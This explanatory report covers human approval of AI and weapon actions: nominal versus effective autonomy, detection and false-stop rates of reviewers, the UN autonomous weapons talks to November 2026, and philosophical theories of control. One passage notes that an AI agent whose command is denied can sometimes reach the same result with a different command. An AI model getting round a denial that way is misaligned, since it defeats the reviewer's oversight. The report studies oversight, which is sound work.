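# Meaningful Human Control and the Gap Between Nominal and Effective AI Autonomy

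## What human control and an approval checkpoint mean

Meaningful human control is the standard that a person's involvement in what a machine does must be more than a formality. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but the same problem arises wherever software proposes an action and a person approves it, such as a bank loan, a medical diagnosis or a change to a computer program. An organisation can easily require approval, but it is harder to find out whether that approval affects what happens next. The answer can matter a great deal, including to the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

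Clicking "I agree" is the most familiar approval that changes nothing. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, invited 500 Americans aged 50 and over to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service required users to give up a kidney or some other "redundant organ" in exchange for the service, and 83.4% accepted. Most adults would need at least 16 minutes to read the 4,741-word terms, but participants spent an average of 81 seconds on them. 77.6% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. Outside the laboratory, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement.

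A script that always ticks the box would have given the same answer as the NameDrop participants in five cases out of six. Using the script would have made no difference in the sixth case either, because the survey went on to its next page whichever button the participant chose.

### Checkpoints and loops

An approval checkpoint is a point at which a system's proposed action waits for a person to allow or stop it. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes three places to put a checkpoint in an agent's work. The software can pause and ask before every potentially consequential action. It can let the agent act, then show a person the result before committing it. Or it can let the agent run freely and halt only on a warning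 sign, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. Each arrangement contains a checkpoint as long as something still waits for the person's answer, so a message that reports a finished and irreversible action does not count as one.

A person is *in the loop* if the system acts only when that person approves, and *on the loop* if the system acts unless that person stops it. If the person falls asleep, the work stops in the first arrangement but continues unsupervised in the second. One product can use both arrangements. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, which puts the user in the loop. On sensitive sites such as email, it has a "watch mode" that, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), requires a person's active supervision. This mode is closer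 to being on the loop.

"Human in the loop" is an older and looser phrase than this usage suggests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three traditions that give the person different roles. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in the weapons debate, they authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, they provide answers that can serve as training data. A user who approves an agent's actions today may be doing all three at once, usually while trying to get other work done.

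### Nominal and effective autonomy

Nominal autonomy is what the rules allow a system to do without a person's approval. Effective autonomy is how far outcomes would stay the same if every request for human approval were granted automatically. These are working definitions for this report, not settled terms in the field, though the distinction is fairly common.

A system's settings show its nominal autonomy. *Externalization in LLM Agents* treats the level of autonomy as a setting in the surrounding software that an operator can adjust for each task and tool. Effective autonomy depends on what the reviewer does with each approval request. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for banks, sorts agents into five tiers, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action, while at T3 the agent handles the whole task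 and asks for help when it is unsure. If a bank configures an agent for T2 but its approval logs show consistently reflexive acceptance, the framework classes the deployment as T3, "notwithstanding the software's configuration". The European Union's data protection supervisor similarly says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

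Rubber-stamp review is approval without an examination that could have led to refusal. It leaves a system's effective autonomy close to total, whatever the rules require. But a reviewer who refuses half of all proposals by tossing a coin greatly reduces effective autonomy, yet is no more likely to stop a harmful proposal than a harmless one. Effective autonomy therefore measures how much a checkpoint changes, and a separate measure is needed to show whether those changes are the right ones.

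Autonomy in either sense concerns which actions go ahead without a person's decision. It is also separate from having goals of one's own, so a simple script can have a great deal of it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes a related point about robots, whose control software can produce competent movements without maintaining any long-term objective.

### The detection rate and the false-stop rate

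Two numbers describe how well a reviewer sorts proposals. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that the reviewer stops a proposal if it is harmful. The false-stop rate, *f*, is the chance that the reviewer stops a proposal if it is harmless. Both require a standard of harm that does not depend on the reviewer's verdict. The standard is obvious for a payment to the wrong account, but somebody has to choose one for an unfair decision, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

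Neither the detection rate nor the false-stop rate means much alone. A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect detection rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment with language models as reviewers, reports a 99% detection rate alongside a 58% false-stop rate, meaning that most of the correct recommendations were stopped too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which tested several approval screens designed for people, argues that a screen has not succeeded if it reduces unsafe approvals by prompting blanket rejection.

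Langer and colleagues take their framework from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies decisions based on uncertain evidence. The theory separates *sensitivity*, how well a person tells errors from correct outputs, from *response bias*, how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. A warning to be more careful may shift only the bias, so that the reviewer stops more correct outputs as well as more errors, and both *d* and *f* rise. Better information or more time can improve sensitivity, which widens the gap between *d* and *f*.

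What matters is therefore the gap. Let *p* be the share of all proposals that are harmful. Among the proposals that the reviewer stops, the harmful share is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

and this is larger than *p* exactly when *d* is larger than *f*. If the two are equal, the stopped pile contains the same mixture as the approved pile, and learning that the reviewer stopped a proposal gives no reason to think worse of it. If *d* is smaller than *f*, the reviewer is stopping the wrong things. (A statistician could still extract something by reversing every verdict, but nobody runs a checkpoint that way.) A reviewer's decisions carry information, in any sense useful for safety, only if *d* exceeds *f*.

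Medicine has used the same condition for decades. The Youden index, which dates from 1950, is a diagnostic test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, or *d* − *f* in the present notation. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, treat an index above zero as the minimum for calling something a diagnostic test. They also ask for statistical evidence that the index is above zero, since a small sample can produce a positive value by chance.

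### Why the approval rate is not enough

At most checkpoints, *d* and *f* are unknown, and the easiest figure to compute from the log is the share of proposals that the reviewer approved. Suppose two reviewers each see the same 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are harmful, and each approves 97%. The first stops all 100 harmful proposals and, out of caution, 200 harmless ones. The second stops 3% at random without looking at them, which on average means 3 harmful proposals and 297 harmless ones.

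| | Perfect detector | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 9,700 | 9,700 |
| Harmful proposals stopped, of 100 | 100 | 3 |
| Harmless proposals stopped, of 9,900 | 200 | 297 |
| Detection rate *d* | 100% | 3% |
| False-stop rate *f* | about 2% | 3% |
| Harmful proposals that go ahead | 0 | 97 |

The two reviewers have the same approval rate, but one prevented all of the harm and the other almost none. A third reviewer who stopped 300 harmless proposals and no harmful ones would also have a 97% approval rate.

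This is no quirk of the chosen numbers. The approval rate equals

$$1 - p\,d - (1-p)\,f$$

and when harmful proposals are rare, *p* is small and *d* hardly enters. With one harmful proposal in a hundred, going from a reviewer who catches nothing to one who catches everything lowers the approval rate by a single percentage point, if *f* stays the same. Nearly all of the movement in the figure comes from false stops. A very high approval rate does set a ceiling: a reviewer who approves 99.9% of these 10,000 proposals has stopped only 10, and so has caught at most a tenth of the harmful ones. But to work out that ceiling one must already know how many harmful proposals there were, and the log does not contain that number.

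People use approval rates to decide how much freedom a system should have. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses one practitioner's proposal to widen an agent's authority once reviewers approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, and finds no measurements to support that cutoff. It counts correct outcomes separately from approvals because approval can reflect the reviewer's behaviour rather than the system's quality. If approval means approval without changes, the random reviewer in the table exceeds the 95% threshold while letting 97 harmful actions through.

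Hsu and colleagues suggest also checking the log for how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject requests. These measures help identify a reviewer who approves every request within a second, but they would not identify the random reviewer if that reviewer waited a plausible time before each click. Estimating *d* requires proposals whose harmfulness is already known. Hsu and colleagues therefore also propose occasionally inserting wrong but harmless requests, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking what share of these planted errors reviewers catch, separately from how often they override the system.

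### Constraint without refusal, and refusal without effect

A checkpoint can constrain a system even if the reviewer never refuses anything. For example, an office manager might turn down every travel claim above a fixed limit. Once the staff learn the limit and stop submitting such claims, the manager approves every claim that arrives. Nobody could tell from the log whether the manager reads each claim closely or signs without looking. If the office announced that it had abolished the check, staff would probably claim more.

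The comparison in the definition of effective autonomy therefore has to allow time for whoever makes the proposals to find out that approval has become automatic and adjust. If automatic approval secretly replaced the manager, nothing would change at first, and a short trial would suggest that the manager had no influence.

With AI systems, developers who expect a review may adjust by restricting in advance what the agent can propose. The model may also change, because reviewers' responses can become training data, as Mitchell and colleagues note. A model trained on refusals should come to propose less of what reviewers refuse. But such training can also reduce safety, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which it reinforces poor oversight. Even when reviewers are careful, the model learns from them to avoid only the harms they notice.

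Any organisation whose reviewers never reject a proposal can also use constraint by anticipation as an excuse, claiming that the prospect of review prevents harmful proposals. That claim needs its own evidence, such as a record of what the system proposed before the checkpoint existed, or proof that the reviewers stop harmful proposals when they receive them.

A refusal must also take effect to count. Many cookie notices, the pop-ups in which websites ask permission to track visitors, fall short of this. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, examined 1,058 notices and found that 33% offered no direct way to refuse. They also cite a survey of 97,000 European sites by Bouhoula and colleagues, in which 65.4% of the sites with a reject option still placed analytics or advertising cookies after the visitor had explicitly refused.

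A refusal can fail for less cynical reasons. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, hold that people can intervene only if they understand that something is wrong and have the causal influence to do something about it. They warn that bad design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Zhu and Cai likewise consider it a mistake to treat a takeover button as proof of effective control. Often the reviewer lacks time. The decision window is the interval between a system's proposal and the moment when a refusal comes too late. A reviewer who recognises every harmful proposal just after that window closes has an effective detection rate of zero.

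A reviewer who blocks a command may not prevent its outcome, because the agent can sometimes get the same result with a different command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions for AI assistants, recommends that tools let users distinguish between denying a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

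## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

An autonomous weapon can find a target and attack it without further help from a person. In 2013, governments agreed to discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The talks have led governments to debate what a person must do for a machine's attack to count as under human control, but they have not produced a treaty.

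### The origin of the phrase

Article 36 is a British non-profit group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. Its 2013 paper on British policy urged the government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks". Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that the paper also used the phrase to identify weapons that Britain should never develop. The two uses are consistent, because requiring meaningful human control over every attack also bans the use of any weapon that rules such control out, though Zamani finds the double use confusing. Later United Nations drafts kept the requirement but dropped the ban.

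Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, explained the reasoning to diplomats in a 2016 briefing, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The briefing starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in a substantive sense. Roff and Moyes conclude that some human control is necessary and that it must be substantial. They use "meaningful" to name that threshold, wherever it turns out to lie.

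The premise about the button describes rubber-stamp review. It means a military cannot prove control merely by showing that somebody approved the strike, but it does not specify how much that person must understand or how long they need to think.

### What control consists of

In a companion paper from the same month, Article 36 proposed four key elements of human control:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The weapon responds as expected, fails without causing outcomes that should be avoided, and works in a way that its practical users can understand.
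- **Accurate information for the user.** The user knows what outcome the commander wants, how the weapon works and what surrounds the target, including any civilians.
- **Timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention.** A person starts the attack while the information is still fresh, and somebody can stop a weapon that operates for a long time.
- **Accountability to a certain standard.** This covers the commander and also the wider organisation that builds and maintains the weapon and supplies the information.

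These are matters of degree. In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area for longer is under less control, because people come and go and the commander's intentions may change. But a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land. Article 36 accepts that each element needs a test of how much is enough, but does not supply these tests.

The group Article 36 chose the words "individual attacks" deliberately. In international humanitarian law (IHL), the body of rules on how parties may fight a war, an attack is the unit of action that commanders must judge. They must verify the target, choose the means and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. One attack can include many strikes on many objects, so the wording does not require a separate decision for each strike. Article 36 worried that autonomy would broaden what counts as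 one attack. A commander might send drones to hunt vehicles across a province for a week, call the whole operation one attack and make one legal judgement about it. Under Article 36's reading of the law, a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

Much of the control therefore lies in processes and rules. Roff and Moyes describe three layers: design, acquisition and training before a conflict; decisions about attacks during it; and accountability afterwards. Zamani quotes an early contributor to the concept who described meaningful human control as "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control over weapons systems". On this view, a well-tested weapon that fires without approval but is confined to a small area for ten minutes might be under better control than a poorly understood one whose operator approves every shot.

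The drawback is that processes and rules are easier to produce than actual control, and every modern military has plenty of both. Roff and Moyes even allow the capacity for timely intervention to belong to "another system, process, or human", so an automatic cut-out could satisfy that part of their test. However, they require identifiable people to answer for what happens.

### Grading the control

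Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and campaigner against autonomous weapons, tried to make the standard more concrete. In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), Sharkey distinguished five levels of control:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
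4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without a person's involvement.

Level 3 puts the person in the loop and level 4 puts them on the loop. Sharkey considers both inadequate. Approval at level 3 encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, over other evidence. At level 4, the person has only a few seconds to question the target, and the attack goes ahead if they do nothing. Sharkey finds level 2 acceptable only if the person actually deliberates about the targets on the list.

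That condition matters because an operator who always picks the top item on the list is at level 2 in name but adds no more than a reflexive approver at level 3. Someone at level 3 with enough time and an independent source of information, on the other hand, might catch many bad targets. Sharkey's levels grade nominal autonomy. His verdict on level 3 is a prediction about how people behave, so it needs evidence from actual reviewers.

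Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, doubt that one level of human control suits every weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to act and may have no civilians nearby, unlike a drone searching a city for individual fighters. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they match the level of control to the weapon and its setting but keep three human roles constant. People must be able to prevent a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, someone must be legally responsible, and moral agents must make the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

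Their proposal also includes a default. The stricter levels apply to every weapon unless states agree internationally to list it as an exception, because nobody can be confident how autonomous weapons will behave. Without such a default, each military could decide for itself that its own circumstances call for less control. (The question of what makes control genuine in the first place belongs to a separate philosophical literature.)

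### The American alternative

The United States set its own standard in 2012, before Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", when the Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review because they engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

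American officials have resisted the word "control", arguing in a statement quoted by Zamani that it would "obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges in this area". They also hold that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context, and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person. In a working paper submitted to the talks in 2018, the United States explained why control and judgement do not always go together. An operator might control every function of a weapon yet reflexively approve whatever strikes it recommends, exercising hardly any judgement. Conversely, a commander can think hard before launching a self-guided missile that nobody can steer afterwards.

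The example of the reflexive operator is close to Roff and Moyes's premise about the button. Both sides agree that such an approval means very little, but they disagree about the remedy. Article 36 wants states to agree on what the person must know and be able to do, while the American standard leaves the "appropriate" level of human judgment largely to the military that uses the weapon.

### Whether vagueness was a fault

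Zamani mainly objects that meaningful human control has not become a clear and enforceable standard. A 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General collected states' views on what such control involves, including the ability to limit a weapon's targets, change its objectives and switch it off. People must also be able to exercise judgement "to the extent required by" international humanitarian law, but Zamani asks whether that refers only to existing rules or calls for new ones. The same list also applies to very different machines. Some munitions cannot be recalled after launch, though it is fairly easy to identify who launched them. A system that plans whole operations might replace the staff officers who would otherwise make the decisions.

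Article 36 replied to this kind of objection in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are just as vague until someone defines what control is necessary. The group had always offered "meaningful human control" as a way to structure the debate rather than conclude it. The open term also let governments with different expectations of the technology join the same discussion.

The talks partly support this. States that disagreed about almost everything else kept returning to the human element, and in 2026 they agreed on a text about it. But several of them interpreted its wording in opposite ways, so part of their disagreement became one about what the text means.

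### The draft wording

In 2023, the CCW's members instructed a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who kept a running draft. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, "meaningful" has given way to "context-appropriate". The draft treats "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States "should" ensure it through measures that include the following:

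- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or neutralise itself.
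- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Much of this restates Article 36's elements in military language, but the draft lacks a clear consequence for failing to meet them. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a version from November 2024 had prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate control. By January 2026, the draft contained only positive duties, so Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. The draft also contained nothing like Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default.

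The wording changed again in the group's last week, which ended on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment", so that "human" would no longer describe the control. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the debate, records the governments' reasons for caring about the order. Israel had objected that the old phrase might suggest continuing human control over a weapon in operation, when a person could instead exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls armed forces use.

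Ireland had proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. In the terms of section 1, the decision window would close before a person could intervene meaningfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a middle position, agreeing that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon but saying that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

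Bangladesh feared that letting people exercise control "directly or indirectly" would make their involvement remote or procedural. It also warned that phrases such as "can limit" could make safeguards optional. This fear was reasonable, since Canada told the same meeting that the measures were not cumulative obligations, while the ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary. On the final day, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record that it did not read "control and human judgment" as a new legal standard or as a demand for constant direct control.

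The group adopted its report by consensus. Governments discussed it a week later at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement, while Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. France said the report lacked, among other things, limits on a weapon's ability to alter its own mission parameters, and Panama said it lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. New Zealand and others regretted the removal of a ban on making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL.

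### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, which had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty and did not do so. The legal news service Jurist reported on 22 November that the members gave the expert group a mandate to elaborate an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. Presumably, the consensus rule will still apply then and members will still have the same objections.

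The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September, its delegation had asked for a mandate of several years, more meeting time and voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law. Russia argued that IHL already governs these weapons. At the preparatory meeting, it called human control an important element of compliance, but it wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. This position lets a government endorse human control without accepting any outside test of its own practice.

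Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign's worldwide tally was 130 and that its director put the opponents at about a dozen, including Israel. These are an advocate's figures, but the objectors would be heavily outnumbered even with a generous margin of error.

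The ICRC wanted negotiations to start in 2027 and regretted the outcome. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had already proposed stricter rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. Limiting the targets removes some of the judgements a person would otherwise have to make in time.

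### A system whose operator approves every strike

The December 2025 draft covers only weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank options and leave the formal decision to a person. The Israeli military's Lavender system, which marked people in Gaza as potential targets, is a well-known example. If software proposes buildings to bomb, an officer approves each one and an aircrew drops the bomb, the software falls outside the definition, however quickly the officer approves its proposals. The officer must still obey the ordinary law of war, but the draft would add no new duties. Article 36 (2025) itself accepted a similar definition as broadly capturing the systems that need regulation.

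A drone that can attack alone but is set to wait for approval is a different case. On the last day, In den Bosch recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, the drone falls within the draft even if an operator approves every strike, because the setting does not remove its ability to attack alone.

The final definition also refers to a "specific group of targets", which In den Bosch explained as a group that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. He contrasted this with a category of targets within which the weapon makes its own choice, which keeps the weapon inside the definition. A weapon limited to targets chosen by people may therefore fall outside the definition, much like a semi-autonomous weapon under the American directive. If an officer who clicks to accept a target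 nominated by software counts as having determined that target, this nominal approval could help to take the weapon outside the rules.

The December draft would require a person to assess the legal obligations before using a weapon that meets its definition, and those responsible would have to be able to anticipate the effects and limit the operation. States should also train operators, give them understandable interfaces and take measures against automation bias. But the draft sets no minimum time for an approval and does not require any information beyond what the weapon supplies. It also contains no provision for measuring the detection rate, for example by planting false targets among the real ones. An officer who approved every target within seconds would probably breach the duty to assess legality, but an investigator would have no agreed way to show it.

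The July 2024 draft came closer to the problem by extending the definition to weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 (2024) welcomed the sentence as a guard against loopholes. It would have stopped states from using token approvals to exclude an autonomous weapon from the definition, but it is unclear whether it would have covered software that only recommends targets. The December 2025 draft does not contain the sentence.

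## Philosophical accounts of what control requires

The talks in Geneva produced no agreed test for telling a real approval from a token one. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly by adapting older theories about when a person is morally responsible for an action. They disagree about what a person must know and be able to do to have control, and some doubt that anyone needs to approve individual actions.

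An invented example makes the disagreements easier to see. An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein. Suppose a hospital uses pumps that calculate morphine doses for patients recovering from surgery. Too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing. The hospital owns two models:

- **The button pump** waits for a nurse to press Confirm before every dose. The nurse looks after twelve patients and sees only the size of the dose, without the patient's weight or breathing rate. If the nurse presses Reject, the pump proposes the same dose again a minute later.
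- **The limit pump** has no Confirm button. Before connecting it, a doctor who knows the pump well sets a maximum hourly dose for that patient and a breathing rate below which the pump stops. Nobody approves individual doses.

The button pump has a person in the loop, but the doctor's settings on the limit pump probably do more to prevent an overdose than all the nurse's clicks.

### Tracking and tracing

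*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes, like any other event. Responsibility depends on the process that leads to the action. A responsible person has "guidance control" over the action, and this control has two parts.

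First, the process must be moderately responsive to reasons, so that a person using it would recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a broad enough range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may fail this condition because they can see that a stranger in the street needs help but are unable to go outside. The process must also be the person's own, in the sense that they have taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance and is responsible for the result. A brainwashed person fails this condition because they act on somebody else's reasons.

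Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions then apply to the machine and the people around it together.

The first requirement, *tracking*, is that the system be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their definition of responsiveness on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Suppose rain interrupts a Wimbledon final and a viewer mistakes a replay of last year's match for this year's. The viewer concludes that Federer has won, and Federer later does win. The belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost. Similarly, a system that tracks would behave differently if the relevant facts,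 or the moral reasons of the people behind it, were different.

A system can give good results for a long time without tracking the right thing. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. A pump could fail similarly if it used blood oxygen to monitor a patient's breathing. This would work for most patients, but a patient receiving extra oxygen can have a normal reading for a while even as their breathing slows dangerously, and the pump would keep dosing.

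The second requirement is *tracing*. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. For a machine, at least one person involved in its design or use must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends to misuse it, but it is outside meaningful human control because no single person meets both conditions.

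The button pump fails in the same way. The nurse expects to answer for an overdose but cannot tell when the calculation is wrong. The manufacturer's engineers may know when it is wrong, but they consider a confirmed dose the nurse's responsibility. The pump also fails the tracking requirement wherever its software does, because the nurse would confirm the dose regardless of the patient's breathing. The limit pump can meet both requirements without an approval step, because its settings make it respond to the danger that matters most, and the doctor understands the pump and answers for the settings.

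Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute, objects to including responsibility in the definition. She argues that control must affect how a system behaves, whereas questions of responsibility arise after the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that tracing ensures somebody in the chain is able and motivated to prevent harm beforehand. Tracing therefore depends partly on psychology, and it fails if the people formally responsible do not feel that the system's actions are theirs.

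### Whether tracking can be measured

Tracking concerns what a system would do in situations that may never have occurred, so a log of past doses cannot establish it. Engineers could test some of those situations by connecting the pump to a simulated patient, slowing the breathing and checking whether the dose falls, then repeating the test with extra oxygen or a loose sensor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system will respond correctly every time and that a "reasonable threshold" may be necessary, but they do not set one. The tests would also cover only the situations that somebody thought to simulate, so a team that had never considered extra oxygen would pass the faulty pump.

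The same kind of test works for a nurse's approval of a dose. Nozick's conditions for knowing that a dose is safe require that the nurse would refuse it if it were unsafe and confirm it if it were safe. A nurse who always met both conditions would have a detection rate of 100% and a false-stop rate of zero, so the two rates from section 1 measure how closely an approval tracks safety. If 999 doses in 1,000 are safe, a nurse who confirms them all is right 999 times but never knows, in Nozick's sense, that a dose is safe, because the nurse would have confirmed it even if it were unsafe.

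Moral reasons are harder to test than facts. Engineers can simulate a patient in severe pain, but the test has no correct answer until somebody decides how much risk to the patient's breathing is acceptable to relieve the pain.

### Whose reasons count

Suppose the patient wants more morphine, the nurse worries about the patient's breathing, and the managers want the patient home by Friday. The pump cannot satisfy all of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons a system responds to be human and relevant, and these can be a designer's or a legislator's reasons instead of the operator's. They acknowledge that people who disagree about which values a system should follow may therefore disagree about whether it is under control. For self-driving cars, they put the traffic rules set by a public authority above an individual driver's reading of them. By analogy, the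 pump should follow clinical rules, not the managers' deadline. The analogy does not help where the clinical rules leave the choice to the patient.

Their treatment of bad reasons is more awkward. They describe a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong, and that meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct. But elsewhere they fault autonomous weapons for being unable to follow the reasoning that international law requires. The "relevant" reasons seem to be those the person in charge actually has in the first case, and those that person ought to have in the second. If a hospital set its pumps to keep patients drowsy because the ward was short of staff, the pumps would be under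 meaningful human control on the first reading but not on the second. An inspector would have to choose a reading before testing a system.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin with the person who oversees the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective in that role if and only if they have all of the following:

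- **Causal power.** They can change what the system does, or at least its effects.
- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control.** They can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On their account, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions.

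The button pump's Reject button is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that does not work. If the hospital repaired it, the nurse would gain causal power but would still not know when to use it. Adding the patient's weight and breathing rate to the screen would supply much of the missing knowledge. Even then, the nurse might lack self-control at the end of a double shift, because self-control includes the ability to pay attention. An overseer also lacks self-control, through no fault of their own, if the task is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Nurses can also have the wrong intentions without malice. For example, a ward that judges them by how quickly they clear requests gives them a reason to press Confirm.

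All four conditions are necessary, so a hospital that improves only the screen may see no benefit. Time pressure can undermine more than one of them, because a nurse with three seconds to respond may not have time to understand the dose or press Reject.

This list is easier to use than tracking and tracing because each missing condition suggests what to fix. But Sterz and colleagues deliberately let what counts as "sufficient" power or knowledge depend on context, and they do not try to say how effective oversight must be in any given setting. Intentions are also difficult to inspect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, and suggests making the work more satisfying to reduce the risk.

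Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's parameters as a way of overseeing it, so the doctor who sets the limit pump can satisfy all four conditions without approving every dose.

### Control set in advance

In *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood (2026) separates control from approval more sharply, arguing that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can guide or recall it after launch. Wood bases this argument on a distinction between "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a competent user has decided, and "will-offloading" systems, to which the user hands over the decision.

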